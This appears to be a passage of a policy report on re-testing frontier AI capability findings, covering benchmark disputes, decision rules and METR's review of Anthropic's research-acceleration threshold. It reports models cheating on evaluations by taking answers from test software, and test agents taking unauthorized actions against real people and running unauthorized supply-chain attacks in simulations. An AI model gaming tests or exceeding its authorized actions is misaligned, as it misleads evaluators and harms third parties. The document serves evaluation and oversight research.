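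METR decided that none of the numbers was a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and development and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It reached this conclusion because other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, together with the long-term trend in AI capabilities, led it to believe that Sol was not far ahead of existing models.

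Published scores fit that judgment. R&D World reported 88.8 for Sol and 88.0 for its predecessor, GPT-5.5, on one benchmark. Cheating usually inflates a score, so it is unlikely to have hidden a large improvement. But two models that both score close to 90 have little room to differ. METR's conclusion may well be right, but it depended partly on the developer's data, so any error in that data could affect it.

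A better way to handle cheating is to close the loophole, state the rules clearly in the prompt and rerun the affected tasks. METR believes that the wording of tasks and prompts can influence how often models cheat. The problem goes beyond one model. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update on public models, that these capabilities were getting harder to measure.

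### Other runs that are hard to score

Runs that never finish cause the same difficulty. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) describes the foundation's test of OpenAI's o3, at its highest reasoning setting, on 100 visual puzzles. The model answered only 37, and 82% of those answers were correct. The score is 82% if the missing runs are dropped and 30% if they are counted as failures. ARC Prize refused to rank the model on either basis, because the puzzles it answered early tended to be easier.

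Strict formatting rules can lower a model's score. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs public benchmarks, found that Yi-34B-Chat scored 15% on multiple-choice questions where guessing would give 25%, because its answers were in the wrong format. Someone checking for sandbagging could easily take such a score as a sign that the model can identify the right answers but is avoiding them, so it makes sense to check the format first.

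Two evaluators can even get different time horizons from identical runs if they fit different curves. METR's method assumes that tasks get steadily harder for AI as the logarithm of human working time increases. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) relaxes that assumption and finds, using data on 228 tasks and 26 models, that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. Evaluators who disagree about a horizon should compare success rates on the same tasks before fitting a curve.

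### When a re-test finds less

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath. The following April, Epoch AI, which had created the benchmark, tested the newly released o3 and got about 10% (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). OpenAI's announcement had not been false because, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*, the company had said that the 25% came from "aggressive" computing settings and had also published a lower score that matched Epoch's.

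Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a better scaffold, more computing or a different set of problems. The December version of FrontierMath had 180 problems, while Epoch used a later one with 290. The released model also differed from the one OpenAI had announced. In ARC Prize's puzzle tests, the December preview scored 76% with limited computing and 88% with the limits lifted, while the released o3 scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium. OpenAI confirmed that it had tuned the released model for chat and other products, and that customers couldn't buy as much computing for it as the preview had used. The preview's training data had also included 75% of the puzzle dataset. Because so much changed at once, nobody outside OpenAI could say how much each change contributed.

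A smaller model, o3-mini, shows a similar gap. OpenAI reported 32% on FrontierMath and Epoch AI got 11%, according to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*. Epoch gave much the same explanation and added that it did not fully know OpenAI's methods.

Government testers have also found less capability than developers reported. In April 2026, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier when scored on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to publish, but it was about eight months behind on CAISI's benchmarks.

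CAISI and DeepSeek mostly agreed on individual scores. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, where DeepSeek's model got 90% and Claude Opus 4.6 got 91%. The model trailed by more on other tests, such as PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, where it scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. CAISI had committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't have picked the ones that made the model look weak. DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks could have favored its model, or the public questions could have leaked into the model's training data.

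Three months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reached a similar result for another Chinese model. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. A re-tester can also easily underestimate a model, as CAISI's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower until it used a prompt that Z.ai had published.

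These lower scores don't cancel genuine higher ones. If FrontierMath had measured something dangerous, OpenAI's 25% would still have been evidence of what the preview model could do with plenty of computing power. These cases also come from ordinary benchmarks, where developers want high scores, so they don't suggest that re-tests of below-threshold findings will usually produce lower scores.

### Tracing the difference to its cause

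Different scaffolds can produce a sizable gap in scores, even between competent testers. Epoch AI found that changing only the scaffold shifted scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for the open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking. The service that hosts an open-weight model can affect its score even more, because some hosts cut answers short or return errors that an evaluator may score as failures.

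The test itself can also contain errors, so two evaluators who use the same faulty answer key can agree on a wrong score. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* announced an update to fix errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems.

| Possible cause | How to check |
|---|---|
| Version | Run both versions with the same setup |
| Compute | Count only the successes that came within the smaller budget |
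| Scaffold | Run each team's scaffold on the same version |
| Hosting | Reproduce a score that both teams accept |
| Tasks or answers | Rescore both sets of runs on shared tasks with a corrected answer key |
| Cheating | Read every successful transcript and repeat the affected tasks |

These checks need full records from both teams. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 55% over Epoch AI's 16 runs of GPQA-Diamond, while Anthropic had reported 65%. Epoch believes the settings differed but notes that evaluators often don't publish theirs, so it's hard to tell which setting mattered.

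### Three successes against nine

Chance can also produce a disagreement. Suppose a developer's threshold is a 30% success rate on a simulated attack. The developer makes 20 attempts, succeeds in 3 (15%), and reports that the model is below the threshold. A re-tester makes 20 attempts and succeeds in 9 (45%).

Neither result is precise, so the two may not contradict each other. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard way to show the uncertainty in a success rate, runs from about 5% to 36% for the developer and from 26% to 66% for the re-tester. Both intervals include the threshold. If the model's true success rate were exactly 30%, a result as low as the developer's would occur about 11% of the time, and so would one as high as the re-tester's.

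The difference between the two results might be due to chance. Chance alone would split the 12 successes in 40 attempts between the teams at least this unevenly about 8% of the time (Fisher's exact test, two-sided p = 0.08). That is some evidence of a real difference, but weaker than the usual 5% standard requires.

More attempts would help if the two teams kept succeeding at the same rates.

| Attempts by each team | Developer's interval | Re-tester's interval | p-value |
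|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5–36% | 26–66% | 0.08 |
| 40 | 7–29% | 31–60% | 0.007 |
| 60 | 8–26% | 33–58% | Under 0.001 |

With 40 attempts each, the developer's interval would fall just below the threshold and the re-tester's just above it. The difference between the setups would then be real, and the teams could look for its cause.

The rates might instead move toward each other. If both setups really succeed 30% of the time, more attempts will show that the teams' results agree, but not which side of the threshold the model is on. It takes about 320 attempts to narrow the interval to 5 points either way, and even then the teams couldn't tell a true rate of 29% from one of 31%. They need a rule for results that stay too close to the threshold to classify.

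They should also fix the number of attempts in advance. A team that checks its results after every batch and stops as soon as they look significant is more likely to find a difference that isn't there. With five equal batches and a 5% error rate at each check, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%.

### If the two setups differed

If both teams used the same version, scaffold, budget and scoring, the best estimate comes from combining their attempts. That gives 12 successes in 40 attempts, exactly 30%, with an interval of 18–45%. The combined result no longer supports the developer's finding, but it doesn't prove the opposite.

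If the re-tester used a better scaffold, the teams shouldn't combine their results, and they don't need to prove that one outperformed the other. The question is whether the model reaches 30% with the better scaffold, so all further attempts should use it. If the re-tester made 40 more attempts and 18 succeeded, its total would be 27 of 60, the interval would start at 33%, and the developer wouldn't need to run anything.

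A larger budget is easier to account for. Suppose that only three of the re-tester's nine successes came within the developer's token limit. Both teams then have 3 of 20 at that limit, and the larger budget explains the whole gap. They can stop arguing about the model and discuss whether a realistic attacker would pay for the larger budget.

If the re-tester used a later version of the model, both results may be correct, as with AISI's two tests of Mythos Preview.

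The way cheating is counted could reverse the outcome. Suppose the re-tester's staff read the nine successful transcripts and find that in four of them the agent took the answer from the test software. The score is 25% if those four count as failures (5 of 20), 31% if the staff drop them (5 of 16), and 45% if they count as successes (9 of 20). Only the first score is below the threshold, so a team that decided how to count the four runs after seeing the scores could pick the result it wanted.

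The calculation also changes if both teams attempted the same 20 tasks once each, because they can then compare results task by task. If the re-tester solved the three tasks the developer solved and six more, six results changed from failure to success and none changed the other way. Chance would produce a split that one-sided, in either direction, only about 3% of the time. The same totals are now fairly good evidence that the re-tester's setup was better, though they don't prove that its success rate exceeds 30%.

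### Rules for deciding

Someone still has to decide what follows from two conflicting results. The table below compares some possible rules, assuming that every team makes 20 attempts with an equally good setup and that a model reaches the threshold with at least 6 successes. The joint re-run replaces the separate results with 40 new attempts and requires 12 successes.

| Rule | Chance of catching a model whose true rate is 40% | Chance of a false alarm for a model whose true rate is 20% |
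|---|---|---|
| The official tester's result governs | 87% | 20% |
| The higher result governs | 98% | 35% |
| Both results must reach the threshold | 76% | 4% |
| The teams make 40 attempts in a joint re-run | 93% | 9% |
| A third evaluator decides if the first two disagree | 96% | 10% |

Each test result is a lower bound on what the model can do, so it makes sense to let the higher valid result govern. This rule catches almost every dangerous model. To be valid, a result must come from a re-tester who used the agreed version and access, excluded successes achieved by cheating, and didn't tune the agent on the scored tasks. Even with these conditions, the rule produces the most false alarms, because a model has two chances to cross the threshold by luck.

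Letting an official tester's result govern is quick and makes clear who decides, but the official tester can be the one with the weaker test. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompts, scaffold and token budgets. If its low score automatically replaced a developer's genuine higher one, the process would discard the better evidence.

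In a joint re-run, the developer and the re-tester agree on the setup and watch the attempts together. This removes most accidental differences and makes it hard for either side to reject the result later. CAISI and UK AISI have jointly evaluated the Chinese model Kimi K3, so two official testers can work this way. Their case was relatively easy because Kimi K3 is an open model and neither institute was defending an earlier finding. Two teams in a dispute might compromise on a setup weaker than either would have built alone, so a joint re-run should include each team's best setup.

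A third evaluator brings a fresh view but needs the same access, which takes time to arrange. The figures in the table also depend on all three evaluators being equally good. If two teams use weak scaffolds and one uses a strong one, a majority vote favors the weak ones. A third evaluator is more useful for checking specific facts, such as whether a disputed transcript contains cheating or whether the winning setup works again on new tasks.

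An expert panel is suited to evidence that can't be reduced to a success rate. For example, Anthropic's CB-2 finding for Mythos 5.1 relied heavily on experts' opinions of how helpful the model was, and running more attempts wouldn't settle a disagreement about those opinions. But panels are slow, and the choice of members can decide the outcome. Members should disclose their ties to developers and publish any dissent.

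### Two precedents

Other fields have settled similar questions in advance. In the United States, carmakers run their own emissions tests before selling a new model, and the Environmental Protection Agency can test the vehicle again. If it does, the agency's valid result officially replaces the carmaker's figures for that test. This works partly because both sides follow the same detailed procedure. This system didn't stop Volkswagen from cheating, which researchers uncovered by measuring emissions on the road.

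Under anti-doping rules, officials divide an athlete's urine into an A sample and a B sample when they collect it. If the A sample tests positive, the athlete can ask for an analysis of the B sample and can attend or send a representative. If the B sample doesn't confirm the result, the positive finding no longer counts. The sealed B sample is like a preserved copy of the exact checkpoint that the developer tested, and letting the athlete observe is like a joint re-run.

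The anti-doping decision rule is a poor model for dangerous capabilities, though. It requires two positive results to protect athletes from false accusations. In the table, requiring both results to reach the threshold misses about a quarter of models with a true rate of 40%. A developer could also defeat the rule by running a weak first test.

### Why the rules should come first

In the example of 3 and 9 successes, using the higher result puts the model above the threshold, requiring both results to exceed the threshold puts it below, and combining the attempts puts it exactly at 30%. Once both sides know the results, each can see which rule helps it. If they choose the rule beforehand, neither can be sure which one will help, so they have more reason to choose a fair one.

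The parties also need to record exactly which claim is in dispute. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI changed figures in its Astra announcement within hours. The listed score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on one test went from 87.8% to 78%, and by the next day it was 83%. OpenAI said that it always checks results before publication and that changes between a draft and the final version are normal. Even if they are, a re-tester needs a dated copy of the original claim and the runs behind it.

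A workable agreement could let the higher valid result stand provisionally, then require a repeat of the setup that produced it, in case it was luck. In the example, the re-tester's 9 of 20 would lead to 40 new attempts with its agent, and at least 12 successes would overturn the finding. The repeat would catch about 93% of models with a true success rate of 40% in that setup and wrongly flag 9% of those with a rate of 20%. These figures match those for the joint re-run in the table. The agreement would count successes achieved by cheating as failures, but require new attempts at the affected tasks once the loophole is fixed. A third evaluator, named before the runs, would settle disputes over transcripts.

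The agreement should also specify what happens if the developer withdraws access, or if so many attempts fail for technical reasons that the test gives no result. Treating such cases as support for the below-threshold finding would reward the developer for an incomplete test. It would be safer to record the finding as unconfirmed and keep the stronger safeguards in place until the evaluator can finish.

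## METR's re-examination of Anthropic's AI research threshold

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI was speeding up its research, but not enough to cross the company's threshold for automated AI research. METR spent eleven weeks reviewing the company's internal data and concluded in November that the models might have crossed it. In this case outside scrutiny changed a below-threshold finding, though METR relied mainly on records and staff interviews.

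### What the threshold requires

Anthropic watches AI research closely because a model that speeds up the development of its successors could make every other danger arrive sooner. Under the July 2026 version of its policy, a model line can meet the threshold in either of two ways. One is full substitution, where the models could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. This case concerned the other, "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress.

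Dramatic acceleration has two parts. First, Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities overall to improve at double the rate it would otherwise expect. That pace must also be double the fastest rate it has seen, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much to the research. Second, it must be plausible, though not proven, that the doubling comes substantially from automating research or engineering, and not from more staff, computing power or general productivity, so that the trend would probably lead to still faster progress.

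According to a footnote, doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In its example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain, so doubling the rate requires an 81-fold gain in one year. If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress. Doubling the researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve this.

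METR also refers to an "early warning threshold". Anthropic's policy says it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for AI research, with less demanding safeguards, but the entry doesn't define one. METR most likely means the doubling test, because it disagreed with Anthropic over whether progress had reached a factor of 2. On that reading, crossing the threshold means that AI is greatly speeding up progress, not that it can already replace the research staff or that a catastrophe is close.

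Crossing the threshold wouldn't stop a release either. Anthropic plans to respond with ambitious security projects, detailed logs of all critical AI development, and risk reports that outsiders review. It recommends further measures for the whole industry, including security strong enough to resist nearly all state-backed thieves and controls that would work even against a company's chief executive. But it says it can't commit to those measures on its own.

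### Earlier reviews with less access

METR had already reviewed Anthropic's previous risk report, from February 2026, which put the risk of catastrophe from automated research at "very low" for Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* was based mostly on the report itself and some non-public material. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate.

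Much of that evidence came from a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field.

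Testing the models directly became less informative as they improved. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved, and METR could not put an upper limit on its abilities without building more hard tasks. METR thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it sometimes misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success. METR said a more confident judgment would require more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

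By September, when METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1, information from Anthropic had become the main evidence. The company supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR ran only a few tests of its own, over ten business days.

### What Anthropic reported in August

Anthropic published its next risk report on August 14, covering the period up to July 15, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It covered models including Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2, which Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described as apparently more powerful. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "low". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) found "noticeably less conviction" behind the rating because the company's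 best task-based tests had saturated, meaning models scored too high for the tests to tell them apart.

With those tests exhausted, the finding depended on estimates of how fast research was going. In the public report, Anthropic described the speedup as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR also received a less definite private version. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, which the company thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

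The public wording, "less than two", was a fair summary of the central estimate, but it left out the information readers most needed to judge whether to trust the finding. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR's main study ran from August 12 to October 29. It started two days before Anthropic published the risk report, so no public objection triggered it. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that Anthropic had invited the evaluators in. The effort involved about two and a half full-time staff and about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*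 (2026).

The evaluators saw measurements from several stages of model training, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and records of computing power, headcount and AI use. They also saw Anthropic's analyses of the speedup and its forecasts for a future model. They did not ask for or receive access to run the unreleased models.

Anthropic could decline individual requests. Midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR could therefore say less about Anthropic's priorities, but this has little bearing on whether progress had doubled.

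### The index and the estimate

To measure a rate of progress over several years, METR needed a scale that covers both old and new models. A single benchmark can't cover that range, because early models fail nearly all of a hard test and later models pass nearly all of an easy one. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single score, which lets researchers compare models tested on different benchmarks. Anthropic has its own version, the AECI, which includes its unreleased models.

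METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compares how quickly these scores rose before and after October 2025. Its main estimate is that they have risen 1.9 times as fast since then. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before October 2025.

| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier rate |
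|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It implies about a 40% chance that the true multiple is 2 or more, if treated loosely as a probability distribution centered on 1.9. So the main analysis only slightly favors the conclusion that the threshold has not been crossed.

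The interval understates the uncertainty because it doesn't account for the choice of statistical assumptions. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Someone who wanted to place Anthropic on either side of the threshold could have found a defensible model that did so.

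METR gave two possible reasons why the figure was lower, at 1.4, when it included other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case including their scores could mislead. The threshold concerns progress at Anthropic, so the figure of 1.9 for Anthropic's models alone is more relevant, but the gap between the two figures is a reason to be cautious about it.

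The result also depends on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. Anthropic's progress may have been relatively slow before late 2025, which would make the increase look larger. For example, if its fastest three generations had improved 10% faster than METR's baseline, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to about 1.7.

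The estimate had been rising with newer models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites a figure of at least 1.5 in the documentation for Opus 5.5, about six weeks earlier, and about 1.7 in the documentation for a Haiku model. He argues that the public models alone could still suggest a single jump with the first Mythos model rather than a lasting change of pace. The unreleased models make that hard to believe, and only someone inside the company could have included them.

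### Whether AI caused the speedup

Even a clear doubling would not meet the threshold if it came from hiring or from one good idea. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup. It thought other non-AI factors probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the speedup, perhaps about 80%. METR called this judgment substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

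The interviews gave mixed evidence on how much AI had contributed to the faster pace of research. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest cause. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. People voted with emoji, and a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for the result.

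The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024, suggesting that Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did. Each company's models began to improve about twice as fast once, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. OpenAI's speedup came around the time it introduced reasoning models, when coding agents were too weak to explain it.

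This is a serious alternative because OpenAI's faster pace lasted, which means a lasting change at Anthropic isn't by itself evidence of automation. It also fits METR's view that non-AI factors mattered in late 2025. But it conflicts with METR's view of what was sustaining the pace a year later, and readers can't properly compare the two explanations because METR's evidence on that point isn't public.

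Part of the rise may also come from a new, larger class of model. Anthropic had earlier placed Mythos Preview 5.8 points above its old trend, while the later Opus 4.7 was only about 1 point above. When dprkay redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos followed by a steeper slope, the new slope was 1.63 times the old one, which would still be a large acceleration but less than a doubling.

### Two verdicts on the July models

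METR agreed with Anthropic that the models that existed on July 15 posed a low catastrophic risk, but it found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

The two parts are compatible. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". People were still doing the research, but faster. The doubling test is meant to give warning before AI can do the research without them.

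In its review of the February report, METR could show that a survey was weak, but it had to look elsewhere for reasons to accept or reject the conclusion. The extra access it had in the later study let it recalculate Anthropic's own indicators and challenge the finding itself. METR still concluded only that a crossing of the threshold was plausible, and the staff who worked on the study did not all agree that progress had about doubled.

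### What the redactions hide

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still state its highest-level conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence that were missing, which included important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions, according to METR, was to withhold confidential details that might help competitors speed up. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees the company's scaling policy, made the same argument and called the details commercially sensitive, while acknowledging that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The argument has some force, since a public account of how to double the pace of AI research could spread the danger that the threshold is about. But the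 redactions also protect Anthropic from competitors, and outsiders can't tell which purpose a particular one served.

The test covers both the pace of progress and its cause, and the redactions make the cause harder to check. Outsiders can check the pace to some extent because the change in late 2025 also appears in the ordinary public index. They have very little evidence about the cause, because the material METR could not publish includes its reasons for attributing most of the current speedup to AI and its analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow progress.

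Mowshowitz infers that METR has a stronger case than the one it could publish, but the redacted evidence may not be decisive. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. METR admits that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

### Has Anthropic now met the threshold?

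The same week METR published its study, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The statement was in its S-1, the document a US company files before first selling shares to the public. In August, Anthropic had told the public only that it was below a factor of 2.

Ajeya Cotra (2026) went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writing that the threshold appeared to have "already been crossed". She works at METR but had no part in the study and did not see the unredacted version. She reasoned that METR had found progress about twice as fast as before and had judged AI to be the main reason it was still that fast, which are the policy's two conditions.

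Her reading is natural if METR's central judgment is right and its baseline is close to the one in the policy. Anthropic's more cautious wording is also defensible, because the main estimate is 1.9 and the spread is wide. The policy doesn't say how confident the company must be that progress has doubled, so both sides can accept the same numbers and still disagree. But the policy also counts progress that Anthropic only expects, which makes it harder to justify waiting for a clear measurement above 2.

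Cotra also estimates how much faster researchers must work for the overall pace of progress to double. Computing power isn't growing any faster, so algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labor and experiments matter equally, and computing power keeps growing as before, the speedup in labor has to be the square of the speedup in algorithms, or about four to nine times. She raises this to roughly ten because faster research uses up the easiest ideas sooner.

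The figure is very uncertain, and its closeness to the 12 in the Slack polls may be a coincidence. The calculation is more useful for showing why different kinds of speedup should not be confused. Anthropic had said that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), also at METR, estimated in July that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming the code was as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagreed, but even if he was right, doubling researchers' output falls well short of what Cotra thinks is needed to double overall progress.

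### What running the models again could have added

The threshold concerns how fast a company's models improve and why. Testing a single model can't measure either, so a better scaffold or a larger token budget would not have settled this dispute. But METR relied on Anthropic's benchmark scores. If Anthropic had got better at elicitation over the years, its newer models would look stronger relative to the older ones than they really were, and the slope would be too steep. An evaluator could check this by running several old and new models with the same setup. That would make the 1.9 figure more reliable, but it would not show whether AI or hiring was responsible.

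Agreeing on more beforehand would have helped at least as much. The policy could specify which models form the baseline, which version of the index to use, and what Anthropic will do if the estimate falls between, say, 1.5 and 2.5. METR would still have needed Anthropic's records, but it would already have been clear how Anthropic would respond to a result of 1.9.

METR's verdict on the July 15 models also came late, on November 5, sixteen weeks after that date. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, and Mythos 5.2 followed four days later. If the pace of progress had doubled, those sixteen weeks brought as much progress as about seven months would have at the earlier pace.

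## Whether re-testing is the right remedy

When delays are as long as METR's, critics of a finding may do better to ask for something other than a second examination. For example, they could ask the developer to apply stronger safeguards at once or publish more of its evidence.

### The case for a second test

A company that publishes a below-threshold finding is judging its own product, and people outside the company would suffer most of the harm from a mistake. Stronger safeguards can limit that harm, and fuller reports make mistakes easier to spot, but only another test can show that a model has a capability its developer thought it lacked.

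A cheap second test can substantially change the result. In September 2026, the consulting firm Booz Allen ranked 18 models on their ability to break into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a cheap harness, or scaffold, then closed the gap. A government that had relied on the first ranking could have restricted one model and overlooked others that needed only a little extra software to match it.

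Government testers may also know things that a company doesn't. AISI argued in 2024 that state evaluators have special expertise in national security risks and can build it into their tests.

Outside testing can also benefit developers. In June 2026 Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers to comply with the US export-control directive. Riegler and colleagues report that the government lifted the directive, with conditions, after CAISI researchers tested the models' safeguards and judged them "extraordinarily strong". CAISI tested the safeguards rather than the models' abilities, but its work helped Anthropic get both products back on sale.

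### A second failure is still not proof

Tests give only lower bounds on a model's capabilities, as Barnett and Thiergart argue, so critics of a re-test that finds nothing can still say that a third team would have found something.

But a government can make a reasonable decision without proof. Suppose it thinks there is a 20% chance that a finding is wrong. It commissions a re-test that would catch 70% of the dangerous models the developer missed and would never raise a false alarm. If the re-test finds nothing, the chance that the finding is wrong falls to 7% (0.06/0.86). That may be low enough to accept if the possible harm is moderate, but probably not if it is a pandemic.

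Re-testing helps little if the second team has the same blind spots as the first. A re-test that catches only 20% of the models the developer missed lowers the chance of a mistake from 20% to 17%. So it's worth asking the evaluator what it will do differently before commissioning a re-test.

The objection is harder to answer when the threshold is about a model acting on its own, because outdoing human attackers is then not enough. In that case, a second low score provides little reassurance.

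### The answer may come too late

A re-test can be correct about one model and still mislead people about the newest ones. This can happen quickly, as it did with AISI's hardest cyber range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range. The security firm SpecterOps helped, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

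Earlier ranges contained a weak route for the agent to find, but AISI planted none in Zero Energy. The agent starts with a connection to the network but no login. It has to reach the research department's systems and recover a scrambled copy of the main administrator's password.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on December 1 that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved the range in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote on X, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

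OpenAI was preparing to release Sol in June, and by early September it had concluded that Astra met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Suppose an evaluator had spent the summer confirming that Sol, then OpenAI's best model, couldn't break into a hardened network. The finding would have been correct, but by the time the evaluator published it, it would no longer have been true of OpenAI's best model.

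The perfect scores should be read with some caution. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the limits AISI acknowledged. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. One important Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A router fault also let the agents disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network, so they could skip the outer machines. Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed, so the gap between the models is more trustworthy than the scores.

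Even that gap may exaggerate the pace of progress, since steady improvement can look like a sudden jump if a range counts only complete success. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found smaller differences on its own tests. On one suite, the average success rate rose from 27% for Sol to 59% for Astra. On another suite's Hard challenges, it rose from 17% to 39%, and neither model solved any of the Elite challenges.

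Evaluators can avoid some of the delay by preparing in advance. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, before OpenAI launched it, and the median run took 15.4 hours. Building the range had taken most of the time, and an institute can do that before any dispute begins. A late result is still useful if people are using the model, or if the developer cites the old finding as a baseline for a new one. But evaluators should say when their conclusion expires, for instance when the developer releases its next model.

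### Testing can do harm

To find out whether a model is dangerous, evaluators often switch off its safeguards and ask it to do something dangerous. In an incident AISI disclosed in August 2026, agents took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations over about three days, until general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour. The attacks did no known harm, but AISI wrote that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this had depended on people being vigilant.

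AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. On October 1, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported three changes: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring of tests, and a review of how AISI designs its tests and the systems they run on. Most testing could then resume. Anyone who wanted AISI to re-examine a cyber finding in August or September would probably have had to wait.

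Refusing a re-test wouldn't remove this danger, because developers run similar tests themselves. But a second evaluator adds more runs and another place from which an unrestricted model could cause damage. The danger may also be growing. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized software supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

It therefore makes sense to try safer methods first, such as rescoring old runs, and to leave cyber re-tests to organizations that can contain the agent. In August OpenAI promised to recommend security controls to outside testers who run higher-risk evaluations. The objection matters much less when the disputed test is a set of written questions.

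### Few people can do the work

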